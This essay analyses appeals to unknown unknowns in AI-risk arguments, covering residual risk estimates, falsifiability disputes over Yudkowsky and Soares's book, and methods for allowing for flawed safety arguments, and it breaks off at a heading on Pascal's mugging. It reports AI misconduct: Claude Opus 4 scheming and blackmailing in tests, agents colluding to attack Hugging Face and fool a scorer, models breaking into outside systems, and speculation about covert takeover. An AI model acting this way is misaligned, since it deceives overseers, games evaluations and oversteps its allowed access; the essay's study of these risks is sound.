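# Critiques of appeals to unknown unknowns in arguments about AI risk

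## What an appeal to unknown unknowns claims

An appeal to unknown unknowns draws a conclusion about a risk from the likelihood that nobody has thought of every way things could go wrong. People have made such appeals about particle colliders, vaccines and genetically modified crops. They now make them about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where the worry is often existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Critics object that nobody can test for a hazard that nobody can describe, and that the same reasoning would work against any project. Defenders answer that not knowing how a system may fail is a good reason to leave room for failure. The two sides disagree partly because they are often discussing different arguments.

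### The terms

Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, write and run code on the company's servers. A safety team lists the ways the agent might do damage. For each, the team estimates how likely the agent is to try it and how likely the monitoring software is to miss the attempt, then multiplies the two probabilities.

A known unknown is a question that assessors have identified but cannot answer, such as whether an AI agent behaves the same way outside a test as inside one.

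The multiplication also assumes that an attempt and a miss are independent. If the chance of each is 1 in 100, the team reports a risk of 1 in 10,000. But an agent that can work out what the monitor detects may misbehave only in ways it misses, and then the risk is 1 in 100, however carefully the team estimated each factor. This is an example of structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model used to assess a risk has the right form, in addition to any doubt about the numbers put into it.

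Now suppose that copies of the agent, running in separate sessions, start leaving each other instructions in the code comments, and that nobody had thought of this possibility. For the team, it is an unknown unknown, a hazard or mechanism that the people assessing a risk have not thought of. Once someone on the team thinks of it, it becomes a known unknown. Whether something is an unknown unknown always depends on which people are considered and when, so nobody can give a current example of their own.

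Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a news conference on 12 February 2002. In CNN's transcript, *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), a reporter asks for evidence that Iraq had tried or was willing to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replies that besides the known unknowns there are "unknown unknowns; the ones we don't know we don't know." A reporter then objects that the question was about evidence, not something unknowable.

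### Three arguments under one name

The most modest appeal is that no list of hazards is complete, so an assessor should leave some residual probability for outcomes that no listed scenario covers. This is hard to reject, because a residual of exactly zero would amount to a claim to have thought of everything. But it is also nearly empty until someone gives the residual a size. A good argument needs evidence about how much earlier lists left out and a way to estimate the residual's order of magnitude from that record.

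A second appeal holds that experts' argument for a system's safety may contain a flaw they cannot see. *12 Risks with infinite impact* (Pamlin and Armstrong 2015), a survey of global catastrophic risks, applies this to speculative hazards such as a collider producing a black hole. It points out that the experts' quoted probability of disaster may be minute, but the chance that their models are wrong is much greater and accounts for most of the risk. Anyone who argues this way needs to estimate how often such safety arguments fail and how likely disaster is when one does, which a simple formula can then combine. The survey adds that a conclusion of safety is more reliable when many independent models and theories support it. Further checking can therefore weaken this appeal, which is a point in its favour.

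Another claim is that a project should stop because nobody can rule out disaster. In *Unknown unknowns*, the philosopher Crease (2016) criticizes an article by Peter Reynosa, a poet and painter, who held that unknown unknowns at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, might destroy the world. Crease calls this a fallacy that turns a lack of evidence into a reason for acting as though there were evidence, and observes that the same reasoning could equally be used to ban mobile phones or vaccines. He is right about that. Stopping has unforeseen consequences too, and the abandoned project might have averted some other catastrophe. Anyone who wants to stop a project on these grounds must therefore explain why the unseen dangers of continuing are worse than those of stopping. Without that premise, the argument is only what Sven Ove Hansson calls a mere possibility argument.

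Crease also makes a stronger claim that seems to go too far. He divides probabilities into established ones, which rest on sound principles and observed frequencies, and "fictive" ones, which he says it would be folly to act on. But no probability for a first-of-its-kind technology rests on observed frequencies of its failure, so his rule would also rule out reassuring estimates, such as the physicists' tiny risk figures for colliders.

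People also invoke ignorance to argue against worrying about AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for policymakers, grants that there are unknown unknowns but still concludes that forecasts of human extinction from AI are far too unreliable to be useful. That may be a fair judgment of the forecasts, but it leaves a government without a probability, which is different from having a low one. The economist Tyler Cowen goes further and uses AI's unpredictability as part of his argument for going ahead with it.

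### How large a residual?

Very few people have put a figure on the residual. Michael Dickens (2020), in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, looked for published estimates and found two: one from Pamlin and Armstrong and one from the philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord gives unforeseen human-caused risks a 1 in 30 chance of bringing about an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Pamlin and Armstrong give "unknown consequences" 0.1% over the same period for what they call infinite impact, roughly human extinction or a collapse of civilisation without recovery. (They put the chance of a catastrophe big enough that it might lead to such an outcome at 5%.)

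| Hazard, next 100 years | Ord (2020) | Pamlin and Armstrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen or unknown | 1 in 30 (about 3.3%) | 0.1% |
| AI | 1 in 10 (unaligned AI) | 0–10% |
| Engineered pandemics; synthetic biology | 1 in 30 | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00003% |
| Asteroid impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00013% |

AI has its own line in both columns. The residual figures exclude AI and the other named hazards, so they are not estimates of AI risk, and the 1 in 30 does not support a high estimate of danger from AI.

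The two columns nearly agree on asteroids, where astronomers have data on craters and orbits, but their residual figures for unknown risks differ by a factor of about 33. Ord says in the caption to his table that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, finds that margin surprisingly narrow and suspects that the estimates are still uncertain by orders of magnitude. The gap between the two residual figures supports his suspicion. Aird was also surprised by how high Ord set the figure for unforeseen risks compared with the rest, since it is about 33 times the figure for nuclear war.

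Pamlin and Armstrong describe their number as a best guess by experts, and the only source they cite for it is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008). That informal survey asked participants at a conference in Oxford in July 2008 to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. Pamlin and Armstrong also mention that the unknown risk could be estimated by finding a limit on total extinction risk, for instance from the absence of visible alien civilisations, and subtracting the risks already listed. They call such methods very speculative.

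Neither residual seems to have been revised since. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord returned to climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI, but did not discuss unforeseen risks. He offered no new numbers and said that none of the old ones had "moved that far".

### The argument from recent discoveries

Dickens thinks unknown risks may deserve even more weight than Ord gives them. For hundreds of thousands of years, he argues, humanity faced a chance of existential catastrophe far below 1% per century, all of it natural. The twentieth century added nuclear weapons and climate change, which look more dangerous than asteroids or volcanoes, and engineered pandemics and superintelligent AI look more dangerous still. If the hazards people noticed most recently are the largest, those they have yet to notice may be even larger. Dickens puts his confidence in the core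 argument at no more than 50%.

He borrows a thought experiment from Ord to show that past lists of risks would have been incomplete. If the scientific establishment of 1930 had listed the existential risks of the coming century, it would have left out nuclear weapons, since physicists discovered fission only in 1938. It would also have missed engineered pandemics, since genetic engineering dates from the 1960s, and AI, which scientists began to discuss seriously in the 1950s. The hypothesis of man-made warming dates from 1896, but warming was not widely recognized as a risk until the 1980s. This is decent evidence that a list made today has gaps, but weaker evidence of how big they are, which the extrapolation is meant to estimate.

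The dates don't fit the extrapolation well, because the hazards with the highest risk estimates are not consistently the ones discovered last. Scientists were discussing the dangers of AI in the 1950s, decades before they worked out in 1982 and 1983 that a nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter, and before most of them took global warming seriously. Yet Ord rates AI a hundred times as dangerous as either nuclear war or climate change. The hazards with the highest estimates do all depend on technology that did not exist, or barely existed, at the time of the estimates, as Dickens notes in one step of his argument. On this reading, the trend supports worry about future inventions but offers little support for the idea that some great hazard is already possible today and has escaped notice. Dickens does have a precedent for that idea in nuclear winter, which went unnoticed for almost forty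 years after the first bombs.

A more basic objection, which Dickens himself raises, is that the trend may come from how people estimate risks rather than from the hazards. He suggests that all existential risks may be unlikely, and that the recent ones look likely because people start with a high guess and have not yet learned enough to lower it. Ord once described how this works for asteroids. Someone who knew only how violent an impact is might think extinction by asteroid quite plausible, then lower the estimate after learning that humanity has lasted two thousand centuries without being wiped out by one. There is no such long record to lower estimates of the risk from engineered viruses.

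Ranking hazards by estimated probability makes the problem worse. Suppose twelve poorly understood hazards each have a true probability of 1 in 10,000, and an assessor's estimates are wrong by a factor of a hundred, too high as often as too low. The assessor will put about six of them at 1 in 100, at the top of the list, and the others at one in a million, where they will be forgotten. The estimates at the top will be a hundred times too high even though the assessor has no bias towards pessimism.

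If so, Dickens notes, the estimates for AI should come down along with those for the unknown. He does not find the objection compelling, because most of human history tells us little about a civilisation with present-day technology, and because the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once. The first reply has some force, but the second doesn't really answer the objection. Nuclear war is among the better understood hazards on the list, so its near misses cannot show that people estimate the poorly understood ones correctly.

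Ord's 2024 talk provides a small test of the objection. He lowered his estimate of the existential risk from climate change, partly because emissions were falling short of the worst scenarios and partly because scientists had learned more. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had long put the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 4.5°C. It narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C, and the extreme cases that carried much of the existential risk became less probable. This is what we would expect if the objection is right, though it is only one case and the fall was modest. Nuclear risk went up over the same years because of events such as the invasion of Ukraine.

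A reader of Dickens's essay pointed out that a risk estimate can be reasonable now and still fall later. If AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology all mature over the next half-century without catastrophe, people in 2070 should think such technologies safer than people do today. That would not make today's worry foolish, and nobody can count on that evidence in advance.

### Unknown hazards and unknown routes

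Another reader suggested that few risks are fully unknown, because Ord's categories are broad enough to include most of what could happen. People have instead missed particular ways a catastrophe could come about within those categories. Nuclear winter is an example. From 1945 on, everyone knew that nuclear war was a hazard, and some feared it could end humanity, though mostly through mechanisms that later turned out not to warrant the fear. Nobody had foreseen the danger from a darkened and cooling atmosphere. Dickens tried to draw up a complete set of categories himself but gave up after about a dozen, including extinction through a worldwide loss of the motivation to reproduce. Categories that broad may cover every risk without explaining how a catastrophe would happen.

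Loss of control of AI is a known hazard in this sense, because it is widely recognised even though the ways it could happen are largely unknown. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, give a reason to expect many unforeseen ways. Developers make current AI systems by repeatedly modifying a random system towards the behaviour they want, so they do not understand the mechanisms in the finished system, and systems that nobody understands are more likely to have unwanted effects. Grace and colleagues list two objections to their own argument. The first is that drug development also proceeds by trial and error with little understanding of mechanisms, so AI may not be so unusual. The second is that the argument makes surprises more likely without showing that any of them would threaten humanity as a whole.

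An unknown hazard belongs in the residual, while an unknown route to loss of control belongs in the estimate for AI. Whether that estimate needs an addition for unknown routes depends on how someone reached it. The safety team in the example above added up the routes on its list, so its total is too low if it missed any. Someone who judges the danger from AI as a whole to be 1 in 10 has presumably allowed for routes they cannot describe, and would count them twice by adding more. Ord's own figure is hard to interpret because, as Aird points out, he never quite says what "unaligned AI" includes. It might cover only systems that seize power, or also systems that make catastrophic mistakes while trying to obey, that faithfully serve a malicious owner, or that upset the balance between nuclear powers as a side effect of their intended use.

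## Can claims about unforeseen hazards be tested?

Critics often say that warnings about AI are unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could count against them. Warnings about hazards that nobody can describe seem especially open to this criticism. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen raised this objection in a 2023 essay, asking what the testable hypothesis was and how anyone would know that danger was getting close.

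*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) gives the fullest version of this critique. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. The paper criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) trained with anything like present methods would have preferences alien to ours and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

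### The objection

Laid out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. The theory makes predictions about superintelligent AI but no testable ones about the weaker systems that come first.
2. When evidence from weaker systems seems to go against the theory, its defenders say that the theory was compatible with it all along.
3. So nothing that anyone could observe before a superintelligence exists would count against the theory.
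4. A theory of that kind gives no good reason to expect a catastrophe, and governments should not act on it.

Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof. They want some prediction about earlier systems, and without one they call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable". To support the second step, they point out that Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about AI long before today's language models. The two did not foresee such models, or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, yet they have not counted this against their views.

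Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because many different goals could lead an AI to act nicely and most of those goals would turn out badly. Barnett and colleagues compare the AI to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Most of the coworker's possible motives are not generous, and they could include a plan to poison everyone, but Barnett and colleagues argue that nobody should believe in such a plot without specific evidence.

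The analogy works well against merely counting possible motives but less well as reassurance, because our trust in the coworker comes from long experience with other people. If the company paid a bonus for every batch, the cookies would be weaker evidence of the coworker's generosity, though they still wouldn't suggest poison. Developers do something similar when they train a model to be friendly.

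### The answer from Yudkowsky and Soares

The page *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* on the book's website says that an AI that deeply wants to help and an AI whose odd drives happen to line up with helpfulness would act alike in ordinary use, so people should look at unusual cases. Its examples include an early version of Claude Opus 4 that schemed and resorted to blackmail in tests, and conversations in which ChatGPT fed users' delusions even though it will readily explain that doing so is harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theory of "alien drives" predicts such cases.

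That is a decent reply to the first step. If bad behaviour under strange conditions supports the theory, then good behaviour under those conditions, kept up across many models, has to count against it. Barnett and colleagues seem to accept this, since they also argue that the evidence goes against the theory. They say that the failures on the list are all "distinctly human", and that people rarely if ever catch an AI plotting to kill everyone, the behaviour the theory would most naturally lead us to expect. But if evidence can go against the theory, it is falsifiable. Perhaps their real complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares won't accept the result. The "human drives" alternative that Barnett and colleagues propose is also hard to refute, because humans have behaved badly in so many ways that it is hard to name a failure it would exclude.

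It can be fair to treat bad behaviour as stronger evidence than good behaviour. Suppose a kind AI would pass 99 tests in 100 and an AI with strange drives would pass 95. A single failure makes the odds of strange drives five times as high, while a single pass lowers them by only about 4%. But a hundred passes in a row lower them about sixtyfold, so many passes together can be strong evidence. The sixtyfold figure assumes that the tests are independent, and a hundred similar conversations may be closer to one test than to a hundred.

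*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also warns on the same page that lessons from language models may not carry over to superintelligence, for instance if AIs begin to modify themselves. This helps the critics, because if the lessons don't carry over, we can learn little about superintelligence from the list of failures either.

### From unpredictable to bad

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a mature AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict" and also "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Both statements can be true, and they explain how with a lottery analogy, which Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a review of their book. Nobody knows which numbers will come up or which ones you will pick, but anyone can predict with great confidence that you won't win.

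We can safely predict that a lottery ticket will lose because we know that every combination is equally likely and almost all of them lose. If somebody had rigged the machine in favour of your numbers, a stranger's inability to name the winning combination would be no reason to expect you to lose. Predicting a bad outcome from AI in the same way therefore requires assuming that few of the preferences an AI might end up with are good for humans, and that training does not steer strongly towards those few.

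*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the book's website, gives some support to the first half of that premise. Yudkowsky and Soares argue there that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, and that even a superintelligence with every human value except our liking for novelty might produce a bad future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the target is larger. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* he argues that developers can aim for AI that follows instructions in safe ways, which leaves more room for error than building an AI that pursues its own long-term goals as hard as it can.

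To support the second half, Yudkowsky and Soares cite evolution, which "trained" humans to pass on their genes, yet humans invented birth control. Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks through many small corrections, directly adjusts every parameter of the network. They think it is more like human learning, in which a child raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. Carlsmith adds that current models start by learning from a vast amount of human writing, so they need to grasp ideas such as honesty and harmlessness early on.

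These are good reasons to doubt that training resembles a fair lottery. They don't show that training reliably produces good motives, because a system can understand honesty without caring about it. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* that nobody knows how to make an AI robustly pursue a particular concept it has learned. Neither side can say how often training would produce motives that humans could live with, so calling such motives "vanishingly unlikely" is too strong for now.

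### What untestability does to a claim

Claims can be called untestable for different reasons. The claim that some hazard exists which no one has thought of is untestable in principle, because a search that finds nothing may have missed it. The claim that the first superintelligence will kill everyone is untestable before the event, because people could refute it only by taking the risk of building one and surviving. Other claims predict what will happen along the way, and people can check those predictions.

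Whether the claim about superintelligence also yields such predictions depends partly on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers must solve the problem while AI is weak, and that their solution must then work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues see a long range between weak AI and AI that could take over the world. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over, and say that AIs at a comparable stage would give developers a chance to notice and correct problems.

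An untestable claim can still be true. If nobody can test beforehand whether a superintelligence will kill everyone, nobody can test whether it will be safe either, so untestability cannot be evidence against both claims. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues argued that logical arguments are still a valid way to learn about risks, especially if the dangerous behaviour won't appear until systems are very capable. That seems right, but confidence in the conclusion then depends on confidence in the premises. Someone who is 60% sure of an untested premise, thinks disaster certain if it is true and gives disaster a 10% chance if it is false should put the risk at 64%. That risk is very high and enough to justify a great deal of caution, but it is well short of the certainty expressed in the book's title.

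### A prediction that could fail

The more modest idea behind many appeals to unknown unknowns can be tested as a prediction that AI developers will keep meeting serious failures that were not on the risk lists they drew up beforehand. If the next twenty serious incidents all matched entries on earlier lists, that would be evidence against the prediction. Incidents at two companies in 2026 provide a first test.

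METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated one of them in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated during a cybersecurity test in July, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about the test's automated scorer so that they could fool it.

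In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she was very wrong about when the investigation began, including the number of agents, their goals, and their willingness to risk failing their own tasks to help the group. She already knew the outline of the incident, so this is good evidence that its details were hard to guess.

The failure was, however, a kind of reward hacking, in which an AI finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Barnett and colleagues had already named reward hacking as one of the most plausible future risks in November 2025. OpenAI has also said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May. METR did not investigate those earlier events, so it is unclear from its findings whether anyone had noticed them in time to add the problem to a list before July.

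Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did. Anthropic says its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents, and in particular that it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. But it also says the incidents were not a new kind of failure. Earlier system cards, its published reports on its models, had described milder forms of the two problems seen in the incidents: reasoning biased towards carrying on with the task, and recklessness in pursuing it.

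So the prediction does well if the lists have to name particular routes to failure, and badly if a broad category is enough. Someone deciding what to test needs to know the route, and by that standard the two cases support the prediction. They do not show that developers are missing whole categories of hazard. They are also only two cases, which people know about because they were alarming, and they do not show how many failures the lists did catch.

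Hindsight can raise or lower the count of unforeseen hazards. After an incident, one person can usually find an old scenario that resembles it, and another can describe the incident in enough detail to make it unprecedented. Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents it had found changed within weeks. In July it called them closer to operational failures and accepted that the models believed they were in a simulation, but by September it had concluded that the models were discounting considerable evidence to the contrary. The number of incidents also changed. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, led to three, and a fourth turned up in August among transcripts the search had missed.

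A fairer test would fix the lists, the meaning of "serious" and the required level of detail in advance. People who did not know which incidents had happened could then try to match real and invented ones to the lists. If the invented incidents matched as often as the real ones, the lists would be too vague for a match to mean much.

Cotra draws a more alarming conclusion from the July incident, writing that it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody knows how to measure that distance. But she also predicts that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a lasting covert operation inside an AI company. The critics ask for this sort of intermediate prediction, though it would be easier to check if she had predicted that agents would set up such an operation, not only that they could.

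### Testing the forecaster instead

If nobody can test a forecast before the event, people might look at the forecaster's record on other questions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this fails for rare disasters. In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, make predictions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a probability of one in a hundred. The question is how many forecasts it would take to have a 95% chance that F has the better average score.

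Two common measures of a forecast's accuracy are the log score and the Brier score. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. An 80% forecast of an event that then happens gets a log score of about −0.22 and a Brier score of 0.04. Narayanan and Kapoor find that telling F from G would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts by log score and a trillion by Brier score, though they leave out constant factors that would push the first figure into the billions. They conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster's habit of overestimating very small risks.

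The figures are so large because F and G answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes swamps the tiny difference in skill. In a forecasting tournament people usually answer the same questions. F and G would then give identical forecasts on 99% of them, and luck there would affect both equally. On shared questions F's average advantage in log score is about 0.000025 per question, and the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is about 0.005. For a 95% chance of finishing ahead, F's expected advantage must be 1.645 times its standard error, which gives

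N ≈ (1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025)² ≈ 108,000.

The same calculation for the Brier score gives about 81,000. Both figures are rough because they rely on a normal approximation, which is less accurate when only a handful of the rare events would happen.

F and G differ only on the thousand or so events with a true probability below 1%, so nearly all of those 100,000 or so questions do not help distinguish them. A tournament of only such events could tell them apart with about a thousand questions, so "undetectable" is too strong for small risks in general. But extinction forecasting cannot supply even a thousand questions. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecast, and a good record on rare floods or factory accidents might not carry over to AI.

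## Can a probability be put on what nobody has thought of?

Nobody can build up a track record of predicting extinction, but governments and companies still have to decide how far to trust experts' estimates. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out how to allow for a mistake in an estimate without knowing what the mistake is. Their main example was the safety of particle colliders, but the method applies to any argument about a risk.

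### The chance that the argument is flawed

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the report's argument is sound. The report's figure is really P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. What the reader wants is P(X), the probability of the catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound. Since the argument is either sound or not,

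P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the one. So

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

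or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

The chance that the report is wrong is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that top journals do, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Longer arguments also have more steps that could be wrong. One analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

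The flaw can be something nobody at the time could have named. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but he left out the heat from radioactive decay, which no one had discovered yet. A sceptic at the time could not have pointed to radioactivity, but could have roughly estimated P(not A) from how often physicists had overturned theories of that kind.

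P(X|not A) is much harder to estimate, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the case for its safety. The case relied partly on natural collisions not having destroyed the Earth, but if they had, nobody would be here to notice. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, lower than before.

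A sensible value for P(X|not A) is roughly what the reader would have believed without seeing the argument. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what this value is for colliders, yet the total probability of X depends heavily on it. If the chance of a flaw stays at 1 in 1,000, raising P(X|not A) from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 raises the total from 2 in a billion to 1 in 10,000.

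### Doubt works in both directions

P(X) is a weighted average of the risk if the argument is sound and the risk if it isn't, so it always lies between them. Ord and colleagues point out that doubt about the argument therefore lowers very high estimates as well as raising very low ones. Two hypothetical cases show how this works for AI.

A company argues that its new model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. An outside reviewer is 90% confident in the argument and would put the risk at 5% without it. The reviewer's estimate should be

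(0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 5%) = 0.59%,

nearly six times the company's.

A critic argues that superintelligent AI has a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe. A reader is 70% confident in the critic's argument and would put the risk at 20% without it. The reader's estimate should be

(0.7 × 95%) + (0.3 × 20%) = 72.5%.

The case for humility in forecasting, stated precisely, is that someone who doubts an argument should move towards what they would believe without it. That may be a higher or a lower number, so more uncertainty doesn't always mean more risk. For moderate estimates the correction may hardly matter. Ord and colleagues give the example of a change from 10% to 10.001%.

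They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should be accepted, the 10% chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### Are the numbers just guesses?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong, or what the risk would be if it were. They conclude that any forecaster who tries to allow for unknown unknowns must be guessing. After Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%, the economist Tim Harford (2026) was similarly scornful, asking in *The problem with P(doom)* why people don't "just make up a number".

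Ord and colleagues agree that no argument can fully account for the chance that it is wrong. But people can study a model from the outside, for example by counting retractions, so P(not A), the probability that the argument is wrong, need not be a pure guess. The objection is much stronger against P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is wrong, because AI has no comparable record. Still, a government that uses the report's figure unchanged is also guessing, because it assumes either that the argument cannot be wrong or that the risk would be the same if it were. It's better to write the guess down so that other people can dispute it.

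People's guesses differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records, tried to persuade each other about threats to humanity. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 12% or higher, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or lower. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's forecasts.

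More recent surveys cover a less extreme outcome, an AI catastrophe that kills more than about a tenth of the world's population. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports an expert panel's answers from May and June 2026. In September the institute asked four leading AI models similar questions and published the results in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

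| Who answered | Outcome by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of people | 5% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of people | 12.3% |

The panel's experts gave 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid, so much of the disagreement may be about how capable AI will become. The experts also answered before the July attack on Hugging Face and the models after it, which may explain some of the gap between their estimates. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this skill carries over to unusual ones.

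Narayanan and Kapoor say that if anyone's numbers deserve some trust, the superforecasters' do. Later results from the tournament don't support this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate on the 38 questions whose answers are now known. The superforecasters did worse on AI progress, giving an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on four AI benchmarks, compared with 24.6% from the specialists. But accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, so the results don't give much support to the AI experts' 3% estimate either.

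Estimates also depend on who is asked. A 2023 survey of AI researchers found a median estimate of 5% for human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% on a similar question among people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard.

The spread limits how much disagreement the formula can resolve. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a follow-up to the tournament, people concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and sceptics put it at 0.12%. Suppose one person from each camp reviews the invented company's safety argument, and both are 90% confident in it. If each uses their camp's figure for the case where the argument is flawed, the sceptic's estimate is 0.10% and the concerned reviewer's is 2.09%. Their estimates differ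 by a factor of twenty even though they are equally confident in the argument.

### Who has to make the case?

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who would restrict AI, which matters when the evidence can't settle a question. They say that when a democracy restricts what its citizens may do, it must not rely on a disputed belief that someone could sensibly refuse to accept. They therefore ask advocates of restrictions to answer the worry that risk estimates are too high. They treat reasons why the estimates might be too low as outside the scope of their essay.

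In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) criticizes a *Nature* editorial from the same year that called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday. Price places the burden of proof on those who would dismiss the risk, arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. For AI, the worst mistake would be to ignore a real danger of extinction, so Price wants those who are sure there is no such danger to meet a very high standard.

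Price's example of a false reassurance is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

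If a precaution causes a loss of C but would certainly prevent a loss of L, then on average it is worth taking when the probability of the second loss is greater than C/L. A larger L lowers this threshold, as Price says, but a larger C raises it. Investigating a danger takes few resources, so even a low probability justifies it. A worldwide halt to AI development would cause a far greater loss. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a halt would cause 8 million deaths by delaying new medicines, and would certainly save 8 billion people if AI were going to kill everyone. The threshold would then be 1 in 1,000, which even the superforecasters' 0.38% exceeds.

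Narayanan and Kapoor warn that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would seem to justify drastic policies, which is why they insist that nobody has a sound method for arriving at the 1%. Their demand for a sound method is reasonable, but they should also apply it to their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate such risks. Placing the burden of proof on either side doesn't settle what a government should do when both restricting AI and leaving it alone might be dangerous.

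### Pascal's mugging

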